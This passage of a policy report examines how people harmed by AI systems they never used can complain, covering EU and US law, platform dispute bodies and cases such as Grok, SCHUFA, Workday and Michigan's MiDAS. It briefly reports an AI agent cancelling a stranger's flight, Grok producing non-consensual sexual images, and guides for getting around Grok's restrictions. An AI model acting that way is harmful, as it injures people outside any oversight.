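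A company may also have controls that its public documents don't mention. The start-up in the flight example might have a staff member who investigates every complaint from an outsider, but not say so in its technical documentation. Shi and DiFranzo therefore limit their claim to what the public can see, and do not estimate how many agents in use have a complaint route.

However, secrecy matters less for contestation than for the other stages. A private recovery procedure might still get Paul a new ticket, but he can't use a complaint route that he can't find. The evidence is more likely to be missing routes that companies publish on support pages or in their terms of service, since this sample would mostly have missed those. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that future work audit complaint channels to find out whether affected people can locate the responsible company and get a correction.

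### Is modular scoping to blame?

None of the three studies compares organisations that use many narrow tools with organisations that use a few broad ones, so none can show that narrow scoping causes third parties to be neglected. They do contain some indirect evidence for and against this.

The best evidence that third parties are left out comes from combining two studies. Li and colleagues found that harms to users were mostly associated with faults from a system's development, especially hallucination (presenting false information as fact), while harms to everyone else were mostly associated with how somebody used the system. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, 59.8% of validated tools address statistical modelling, while 23.2% address deployment and 26.8% address monitoring. The tools are therefore most common around the stages where users' problems tend to begin and less common where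 third parties' problems do, so a developer could apply every modelling tool on the list and still do little for the victims of a deepfake.

Kuehnert and colleagues give an example of how a narrow tool can miss harm to the person a decision is about. AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit, helps developers reduce bias when they process data, build a model and test it. But in research on a child-abuse hotline, call workers given the same algorithmic output made different decisions. So a fair score can still lead to unfair treatment, which a toolkit that stops at testing would not catch.

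This shows how dividing the work by stage can leave harm unprevented, but it doesn't explain why third parties have nowhere to complain. More monitoring tools might have stopped the agent from cancelling Paul's flight, but they wouldn't have given him anyone to write to. The link to stages is also only a correlation, as Li and colleagues stress about their own data. And many deepfakes come from anonymous users whom no deployer is monitoring.

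Tools that cover every stage of an AI system's life offer a rough test of whether broader scope brings third parties in. Kuehnert and colleagues found only two among the 82 tools they counted as validated: an accountability framework for auditors from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft. Their appendix lists neither tool under impacted communities or end-users. The appendix records only whose role a tool addresses, so either tool could still lead an organisation to consult affected people. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that a tool can cover a system's whole life and still be written for insiders.

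A larger study of a single governance tool fits the rival explanation, that companies attend to the harms that cost them money. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the companies involved in 1,901 incidents had disclosed that type of risk in their US securities filings, before or after the event. For half the incidents, they had never disclosed it. They had disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security attacks, but for only 2% of harms to things like democratic processes and the information people rely on. Even when any mention of an AI harm counted as disclosure, 26% of incidents still had no disclosure.

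Filings did cover some discrimination and privacy incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the people affected can hold the company to account for these, whereas harms to society fall on no one in particular. If they are right, companies attend to a harm because the people affected can already complain about it, and a complaint with legal force makes their injury an expense for the company.

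However, the study can't fully separate the effects of incentives from those of scope. Securities filings cover only risks that matter to investors, so their scope is almost the same as the company's financial interest. Allmendinger and colleagues also sorted the people harmed into individuals, groups, organisations and society, but didn't record whether they used the system. The 2% figure is evidence that filings neglect diffuse harm to society, but weaker evidence that they neglect someone like Paul, who suffered a specific loss.

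Researchers could test the cause directly, without much expense, by sending the same outsider's complaint to companies that run their AI governance through one combined product and to similar companies that use several narrow ones. If the first group traced the mistake faster but turned the complainant away just as often, that would indicate that modularity scatters the evidence but doesn't cause companies to reject outsiders' complaints.

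## How do online platforms treat complaints from people who are not their users?

A post on Facebook or YouTube can harm someone who has never opened an account there, much as an AI agent can harm someone who never chose to use it. Platforms first built appeals for account holders who wanted their own posts restored. Some of these channels later opened to people who wanted someone else's post removed, and a few laws now require platforms to accept complaints from people without an account.

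### Appeals that require an account

The Oversight Board reviews decisions that Meta makes about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. At first, it accepted appeals only from people whose own posts Meta had removed. In April 2021, Facebook (2021) announced that people could also appeal the company's decisions to leave up someone else's post, so a person shown in a humiliating photograph could ask the Board to overrule the company.

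The Oversight Board's entry conditions still shut out many third parties. A 2024 version of the Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires an appellant to have an active account on the service that carried the post and to have already asked Facebook or Instagram for a review. Under Meta's *How to appeal to the Oversight Board*, the appellant also needs a reference number, which Meta issues after its own appeals process. A woman without an Instagram account who finds a fake nude of herself there would have to join before she could appeal. Somebody whose account Meta has disabled can't appeal.

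The Board's latest expansion also serves account holders. It planned to start reviewing penalties against whole accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*. There is plenty of demand for such reviews, since one case about disabled accounts drew more than 750 public comments, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. People without accounts have no similar way to be heard.

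### The European route

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives outsiders a way in. The law calls a complaint about a post a "notice", but to avoid confusion with the first link of the complaint path, it is a *report* here. The route has three steps:

1. **Report to the platform.** Under Article 16, any person or organisation can report content that they consider illegal. They explain why, give its exact location and usually leave a name and email address. The platform must tell them what it decides.
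2. **Internal complaint.** If the platform leaves the post up, Article 20 lets the person who reported it ask for a fresh decision, free of charge. Most small platforms are exempt from this step and the next.
3. **Out-of-court review.** Article 21 lets the same person take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified.

A person without an account can clearly report illegal content. The wording of the Digital Services Act also supports their right to complain to the platform and go to a dispute body, because it counts people who have sent reports among the "recipients of the service" who may complain. Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission, in *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act*, likewise tells people who reported illegal content without success that they may go to a dispute body. The European Commission's *Out-of-court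 dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* confirms that the right covers rejected reports, but it describes the route as one for "users" and doesn't address people who have no account. A platform could probably stop many of them from complaining by putting its complaint form behind a login, even if the law entitles them to complain.

Choosing a dispute body is also difficult. The Commission lists nine, each with its own languages and subjects. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. The Centre judges whether a platform followed its own rules, and the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives illegal content as an example of what it does not cover. Somebody whose Article 16 report failed would have to show that the post also breaks the platform's rules, or find a body that decides whether content is legal,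 such as the Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia. The Centre also turns away disputes about impersonation and child sexual abuse material, which both matter a great deal to depicted people.

Review is usually free or cheap for the complainant, and the platform pays all the fees if it loses. But dispute bodies cannot bind a platform, which only has to engage in good faith. A complainant who wants an enforceable order must go to court.

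### What one dispute body decided

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. People who wanted a platform to take something down brought 39% of the eligible disputes. Nearly all the rest came from people trying to recover their own accounts or posts.

| What the complainant wanted | Rulings after reviewing the content | Share against the platform | Cases where the platform didn't send the content |
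|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post that the platform left up | Just over 2,100 | 63% | About a third |
| Return of their own post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About two-thirds |
| Return of their account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | The vast majority |

When a platform does not respond to the Centre's request for content within 30 days, the Centre may make a "default decision" for the complainant without judging the merits. Default decisions made up 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions, or 72%. A platform that ignored the request has little reason to obey the decision, so winning by default may not get complainants what they asked for.

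Complaints about posts that are still online have one advantage, since the complainant can supply the evidence. If the platform doesn't cooperate, the Centre may open the link and review the post itself. It can't do that once the platform has removed a post, which may explain why default decisions are less common in the first row.

The 63% figure is a poor measure of how often platforms get things wrong overall, because people contest the decisions they think are mistaken. It is an even poorer measure of how platforms treat depicted people, because two-thirds of the rulings on posts left up concerned hate speech. Harassment and adult nudity, the two categories closest to a depicted person's complaint, produced 97 rulings, and 40 of them (about 41%) went against the platform. That is well below the 70% for hate speech, though the sample is small.

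Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up, or around half. This is encouraging for third parties in one respect, because a group can complain on behalf of people who don't know about a post or fear the attention a complaint would bring. In March 2026, for example, the non-profit International Media Support complained about a TikTok video in which somebody had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine, and the newsreader did not have to do anything.

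The Centre ruled that TikTok should remove the video, but it was still online in mid-April. Outsiders who use the European route are much more likely to get a hearing than a remedy. The Centre sided with the three groups in 68% of their reviewed cases, or roughly 700 rulings against platforms, but it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. In the rest, the platforms had rejected the ruling or not replied.

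### Removal within 48 hours

The US took a narrower approach with the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and covers only intimate images published without the consent of the person they show. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image, and any identical copies it knows of, within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, explains that the image can be real or fake. A victim therefore doesn't have to find out whether AI was involved or which system made the picture.

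The Act also requires little of the person complaining. For example, Playboy's request page, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, lists a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent, and contact details, but not an account. An authorised representative can send the request, which helps people who can't face looking at the image again.

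The duty applies to sites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what other people post. It also covers those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, as the National Law Review sets out. If a platform ignores a request, the victim can complain to the FTC, but the Act doesn't let them sue the platform over it.

The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline, and it opened a complaint website that day. It then sent warnings to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to make people in photographs appear naked. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In September the agency published a basic guide, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

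By early December 2026, there was no sign that the FTC had taken a platform to court under the Act, though a case could be under way without publicity. The letters don't show how many people have asked for removals or how often platforms met the deadline, so it is too early to say how well the duty works. The companies that received reminders may be complying, but the nudify sites are a harder test because their business is making fake nude images of people.

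Prosecutors have gone further and seized some sites of that kind. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* reported one set of seizures in June. In October, the US Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) announced the seizure of two sites that carried child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A seizure removes everything on a site at once, but a victim can't demand one.

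### Delisting from search results

European data protection law has long given people a working way to complain to platforms even if they aren't customers. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In the 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine must, on request, remove links from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. The public's interest in the information can outweigh the person's right to have links removed, for example when the person has a role in public life.

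Costeja had this right because the information was about him, whether or not he used Google. If the search engine refuses to remove a result, the person can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Both can issue binding orders, which gives this route the strongest backing of any covered here.

By early 2018, Google had received requests to delist about 2.4 million web addresses and had delisted about 43% of them. This shows that a company can process complaints from strangers on a large scale and refuse more than half. The figures are old, count addresses rather than people, and don't measure whether Google decided correctly.

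Delisting is a modest remedy because the page stays online and other searches can still find it. It would help someone whose name brings up a fake video in search results, but it would not remove copies in a group chat.

### Harm that no single report can reach

All these channels handle one post, link or image at a time. In Myanmar in 2017, the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UN investigators later found that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred against the Rohingya, and in 2018 the company admitted it had not done enough to prevent this. A Rohingya villager who had never been online could not have reported thousands of posts, and removing any one of them would have made little difference.

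The DSA tries to address harm on this scale through separate duties. Under Article 34, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, these risks include illegal content, violence against women and harm to children, and platforms should consider regional and linguistic differences. Article 35 requires platforms to take measures to reduce the risks. One measure it suggests is carrying out dispute bodies' rulings, so the platforms' poor record of doing so could count against them here.

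Platforms owe these duties to the regulator, however, and Articles 34 and 35 do not give affected people a right to complain. They also cover only risks within the EU, so they would not have protected the villager in Myanmar.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. They needed only a picture and a few words. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* says the targets included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, and that the photos were ordinary ones from the internet. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the images Grok made and X spread were child sexual abuse material, a figure that excludes images of adults.

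A woman in the EU who found such a picture of herself in January could report it to X under Article 16, with or without an account. If X refused, she had few good options. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't cover X, and Platform Control, a German body, was not due to add all the largest platforms until May. Italy's ADR Center might have taken the case, since it lists the non-consensual sharing of material among its subjects, but X could have ignored its ruling. In the US, the 48-hour duty would not take effect for another four months.

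Even a perfect removal system would have left her in a weak position, because she had to find each picture herself while anybody on X could make another in seconds. The American duty to remove "identical copies" doesn't cover a new picture made from the same photograph. She needed Grok to stop making the pictures, and neither an Article 16 report nor a Take It Down request can require that.

The DSA's risk duties could have helped, but X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual risk assessments. In one of them, it called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok, because Grok is either part of X's service or one of the "related systems" that Article 34 covers. Her article is an opinion piece based on her own forthcoming study, and the European Commission has yet to rule on the point.

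The omission is a clear case of modular scoping, since X assessed the social network but not the chatbot inside it. But it doesn't settle whether modularity or incentives matter more. Musk controls both products, so no outside supplier was withholding information from X, and X itself decided what its assessment would cover. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which looks more like a spending decision than a gap between modules.

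xAI announced technical restrictions on image generation in January. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed an investigation by the magazine *Wired*, which had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's own website. They showed celebrities and an American politician. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. SpaceX, another Musk company, meanwhile told prospective investors that Grok's legal risks came to more than €460 million. That fits Allmendinger and colleagues' suggestion that companies disclose the harms for which victims can hold them to account.

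The company has also tried to shift the blame to the people who typed the requests. Musk said they would "suffer consequences". Police have made several arrests, some after X reported the material. In July, xAI sued a user over such images while facing lawsuits itself, Techdirt reported. Punishing those users is reasonable, but it does little for a victim who wants the tool changed. That month, xAI also went to court to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, has no sympathy for Grok but thinks the company has a good case because the law is so broad that it probably violates free speech.

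In early December 2026, the Commission's investigation of Grok was still open, almost a year after the images appeared. X's €120 million fine in late 2025 was for other breaches, which X agreed in July to fix, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the same week of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. But unlike the risk duties, the ban targets the tool directly and doesn't depend on a platform deciding to assess it.

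### How the routes compare

The table rates each route for a depicted person who has no account with the company involved. As in the table for Paul's cancelled flight, "part" means incomplete and "inside" means out of the person's reach.

| Link | DSA report and appeal | Oversight Board | Take It Down Act | Search delisting | DSA risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No | No | No | No | Part |
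| Named responsible party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standing | Yes to report, probably to appeal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidence | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Inside |
| Body with power to act | Part | Inside | Part | Yes | Inside |
| Remedy | Part | Inside | Yes, for one image and its copies | Part | Inside |

Notice is weak everywhere. The risk duties are rated "part" for notice because Article 35 suggests that platforms label realistic fakes, but a label on a post doesn't alert the person depicted in it. The lack of notice does less harm here than it did to Paul, because a depicted person who comes across the post can complain without knowing how somebody made it.

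Much of the difference between platforms and AI agents is that a post has a web address, which leads to a company that can delete the post even when nobody knows who uploaded it. The address also provides most of the evidence for a complaint. Paul had nothing like it. Legislators could open platforms to outsiders mainly by giving them standing to complain, but for agents they would first have to make it possible to find the responsible company.

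### False reports and over-removal

People who want to silence somebody can also use a complaint channel that is open to everyone. A politician could report an accurate but embarrassing video as a deepfake, or a business could report a bad review as defamation. The platform must then judge a stranger's claim quickly, with little information, and deleting the post is usually its safest choice.

The Take It Down Act gives platforms a strong incentive to remove an image even when the request is probably invalid. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a penalty of up to $53,088, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Suppose a request has a 10% chance of being valid, and the FTC penalises one in a hundred refusals of valid requests. At the maximum penalty, the expected cost of refusing is 0.1 × 0.01 × $53,088, or about $53. These probabilities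 are invented, but few posts earn a platform that much, so it would usually make more money by deleting the image.

There is some evidence that platforms remove too much. When Appeals Centre Europe reviewed posts that platforms had deleted under their rules on nudity and sexual activity, it disagreed with the platform in 111 of 229 cases. One was an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who had blurred it as Meta's rules required. But somebody chose to contest each of these decisions, and the figures don't separate posts that outsiders reported from those that a platform's own software flagged, so they can't show how much over-removal is caused by complaint channels open to outsiders. The Centre also found against platforms more often when they had left a post up, which suggests that poor judgement is a large part of why platforms both remove posts they should keep and keep posts they should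 remove.

The EU's Digital Services Act handles the risk of wrongful removal better than the American Take It Down Act. It requires platforms to tell the person who posted the content why they removed it, and it gives that person the same appeals as the person who complained. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing reports from anyone who keeps sending plainly unfounded ones. The Take It Down Act has no appeal procedure for the person whose post is removed, and adding one would do victims little harm if the image stayed down during the appeal.

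How quickly a platform should act depends on whether it is easier to undo wrongly removing content or wrongly leaving it up. Meta restored the Czech photographer's picture about three months after the dispute began, which was slow but repaired most of the damage. Nobody can recall an intimate image once strangers have saved it, so a short deadline for removal makes sense there, even if it causes some wrongful removals. A short deadline makes much less sense for a video of a candidate in the week before an election, because restoring the video three months later would be useless.

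## What can people do when an algorithm decides about them?

Unlike Paul, a rejected job applicant knows which organisation turned her down. The user of the software is usually an employer, a bank or a public agency, and the law already regulates how these organisations treat people. This helps explain why decision subjects are the best-documented third parties. Their problems often start when the organisation they know about has bought part of the decision from another company, because each can then say the other is responsible.

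### A credit score and the bank that used it

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman called OQ in the court papers was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

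If SCHUFA was right about that, it owed OQ very little. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. There must also be safeguards, such as the right to have a human step in and to contest the result. Another article entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

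On SCHUFA's reading, all these duties fell on the lender, which generally couldn't explain how SCHUFA had produced the score it received. SCHUFA could have explained the score but, on this reading, had no duty to.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023. Its *Judgment of the Court* (2023) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was low. SCHUFA therefore had to meet the conditions of Article 22 itself, even though another company sent the refusal.

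The ruling may not cover a lender that treats the score as one factor among several, and an applicant can't see how much weight her lender gave the score. The ruling came more than five years after OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring. By then, SCHUFA said, it had already erased the disputed score.

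In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a company must explain in plain terms the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the relevant authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The ruling improves access to evidence, at least for people who know they were scored.

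### Can applicants sue the company behind the hiring software?

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another rejection was for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing for the same company. To apply, he had to create accounts on Workday's platform, which the employers had chosen.

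Mobley sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. The federal laws he relied on bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Mobley hadn't sufficiently alleged that Workday finds workers for employers, as an employment agency does. But the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so Workday could be liable if its customers had given it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward, as Mobley alleged.

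At the hearing, the court had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know. If the vendor can't be liable either, nobody is. SCHUFA's argument would have created much the same gap, because the company with the legal duty would not have been the one with the knowledge.

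Workday has since lost a related argument under California law. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, reports that in June 2026 the court rejected the claim that Workday can't be liable where its customer wouldn't be. An employer's agent can be held directly liable for its own discrimination. Many of the plaintiffs live and applied for jobs outside California, but the court let their claims proceed because they allege that Workday designed and ran the screening tools from its California headquarters.

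The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

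Workday's filings show how hard it is for an applicant to prove such a claim. To belong to the group, people must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is "no evidence" of this for the overwhelming majority. Its customers can switch the features on or off. Workday says 112 of the employers involved had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcome from both kinds of employer, a rejection or no reply.

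Workday uses this to argue that its AI didn't cause the rejections, and it may turn out to be right about many of them. But the similarity means that an applicant can't tell from a rejection whether software played any part in it. The records that could show this belong to Workday and its customers. Some of the evidence may not exist, since Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages. A system could still infer age from other details, such as the graduation year on Mobley's CV.

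A government agency could investigate on applicants' behalf, but that has become less likely in the US. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal laws on job discrimination, supported Mobley earlier in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop relying on disparate impact. Disparate impact is the theory that a practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group more than others, even if no one intended it to. Private plaintiffs can still use this theory, which is the natural one for a case about software, but they have to find the evidence themselves.

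### A city law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers hiring software that scores or classifies applicants and substantially assists or replaces the employer's judgement. Employers can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. They must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and say which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Fines run to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

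This gives applicants notice, which the other hiring laws largely leave out. But the tests compare results only by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they wouldn't detect the age and disability discrimination that Mobley alleges. Applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer can refuse. Any fine goes to the city.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. An employer that believes its recruiters keep enough discretion to fall outside the law will publish nothing, so outsiders can't tell it apart from an employer that uses no software.

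The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and three-quarters of the calls didn't get through to that department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one that appeared to break the law, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

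The auditors' findings make it hard to believe that having just two complaints meant the tools were causing few problems. To complain, an applicant had to notice the employer's disclosure, if there was one, know that a city law covered it, and then happen to get useful help from the helpline. The audit is good evidence that a low number of complaints is a poor measure of harm. It can't show how many applicants the tools treated unfairly, because a missing notice doesn't prove that a decision was biased.

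### Fraud accusations in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went much further than the employers in Mobley's case and let a computer system make the whole decision. It launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to look for discrepancies in claimants' records. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out how it worked:

1. The system flagged a record.
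2. It generated a questionnaire for the claimant.
3. It decided whether the claimant had committed fraud, using logic trees (fixed sequences of rules).
4. It started to collect the money, which could mean intercepting tax refunds and taking part of the person's wages.

Michigan Public (2022) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused between 2013 and 2015, but in other accounts 40,000 is the total number accused, rightly or wrongly. The state acknowledged a 93% error rate for findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. If that rate applied to all 40,000, about 37,000 accusations were false. A lawyer quoted in the same report expected more than 35,000 people to be entitled to reversals, so the number wrongly accused seems to be between 35,000 and 40,000.

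Most of these people had little chance to defend themselves. The agency sent its questionnaires through claimants' online accounts, but some never went out and others went to dormant accounts, according to the court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, published by vLex. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so many of the people it flagged had stopped receiving benefits and had no reason to log in. Those who did see a questionnaire were asked, for example, whether they had intentionally given false information, but weren't told why the agency suspected them. If a claimant didn't reply, the system treated the lack of response as grounds for a finding of fraud, according to an appeal ruling published by FindLaw. The agency switched off the automatic decisions after problems in August 2015.

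The claims against the state ended fairly well for a minority. Bridge Michigan reported that a federal settlement required the state to review the computer-generated fraud cases and give people proper notice and a chance to respond. The state repaid the money it had taken but fought for years against also paying damages. It lost in the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022 and agreed that October to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the case began.

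About 3,000 people shared that settlement (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). They averaged roughly $6,700 each before legal fees, but made up fewer than one in ten of those accused. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, the settlement was open only to people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. The date follows from a six-month deadline for this kind of claim against the state. Someone who lost a tax refund in 2014 was therefore too late, even if the questionnaire had gone to an account they no longer used.

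The software contractors paid far less. Four claimants sued the companies that designed and sold the system, and two of the companies, FAST and CSG, settled for $180,000 in total, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies said they would have won at trial, and FAST's lawyers added that the plaintiffs had conceded FAST wasn't responsible for the harm. The settlement did not resolve whether a contractor owes anything to people its customer falsely accuses.

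### Would a benefits claimant do better today?

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, looked for rights that a benefits claimant in North Carolina could use if the state used AI in decisions about them. The title uses the economist Amartya Sen's terms for formal rules (*niti*) and what those rules deliver to people (*nyaya*). The team read 49 documents on AI governance, 31 from North Carolina and the rest from 18 other states, and interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina on AI.

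They found no instrument in effect that gives a claimant an AI-specific right to learn that the state used AI, to challenge its role or to have an AI error corrected. State agencies must inventory their AI systems and notify people those systems may affect. But the duty to notify comes from an internal instruction that also rules out any enforceable right against the state, so a claimant who wasn't notified couldn't do anything about it.

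The state's AI roadmap, published in July 2026, recommends setting up a public feedback mechanism by December 2026 and, by March 2027, telling people when AI is used in decisions on benefits eligibility. It also says that a person should make the final decision on benefits. All of this is advisory. One council member told the researchers, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates."

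The inventories came first because a governor can order agencies to list their systems, while a right to sue or to get a correction generally needs a vote in the legislature. Rules that the executive makes alone are also easy to withdraw. Gaikwad and colleagues note that a 2024 federal memorandum required US agencies to give people notice and a chance to opt out of AI, and that its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements.

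The study covers one state in detail, up to 8 September 2026, and relies on documents the researchers collected. It mentions two state laws and bills outside that collection that might change its findings. The researchers didn't talk to any claimants, so the study shows which rights exist on paper, not how agencies treat people who complain.

### What the EU AI Act gives affected people

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave affected people no right to complain or to receive an explanation. It only required companies to inform people in a few situations, such as when they were talking to a chatbot or when a system was being used to detect their emotions. The final Act, which the Parliament and Council agreed after criticism from human rights groups, added a right to complain to the national authorities (Article 85) and several provisions for people subject to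 AI decisions.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What the person gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26(11) | Deployers of listed high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people | Notice that they are subject to the system | Says nothing about how the system affected the result |
| Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | An assessment that considers the groups they belong to | Leaves out most private employers, and gives no right to take part |
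| Article 86 | Deployers of most listed high-risk systems | On request, a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Gives no right to a new decision |

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits, so the Act could cover people in the same position as Mobley, OQ and the Michigan claimants. Article 86 applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant would have a good chance of meeting that test.

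She might still get a poor explanation. Article 86 puts the duty on the deployer, which in hiring is the employer, who may know no more about the model than OQ's lender knew about her score. The Act makes developers give deployers enough information to interpret a system's output. But explanations can lose accuracy as they pass between companies, as they did in Hopkins and colleagues' simulations, and a general product manual doesn't explain why one application scored badly.

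Gaikwad and colleagues report that an amending regulation has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those duties include Articles 26 and 27. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so applicants probably can't make much use of it before then either. Until that date, a decision subject in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and ordinary discrimination law.

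### How often does anyone ask them first?

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to assess the impact of data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", but it can leave out anything that would harm commercial interests or security. The AI Act's impact assessment is weaker on this point. Article 27 doesn't require deployers to consult anyone, and the preamble only suggests that they could involve representatives of affected groups.

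Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how often organisations consult people under Article 35(9). The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish their assessments, so outsiders can't easily check. An organisation that decides consultation isn't "appropriate" will rarely have to defend that decision in public.

The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Few of the governance tools that Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed gave affected communities any role. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research showing that most participation efforts in AI inform or consult people without giving them a share in the decision. They found a similar pattern among the bodies that write AI policy. Kentucky's task force heard from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Salesforce, among others. One member of North Carolina's council said that "the big gap is the average North Carolinian", and another member heard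 from vendors more often than from constituents. These bodies were making general policy, though, and an agency assessing a single system might find it easier to identify the people it affects and ask them.

One requirement in Article 27 could help after harm has occurred. The assessment must describe what the deployer will do if a risk materialises, including its arrangements for complaints. A benefits office filling in that part of the form may realise it has no complaint channel and set one up. But the Act doesn't specify how quickly the office must reply or what it must be able to correct.

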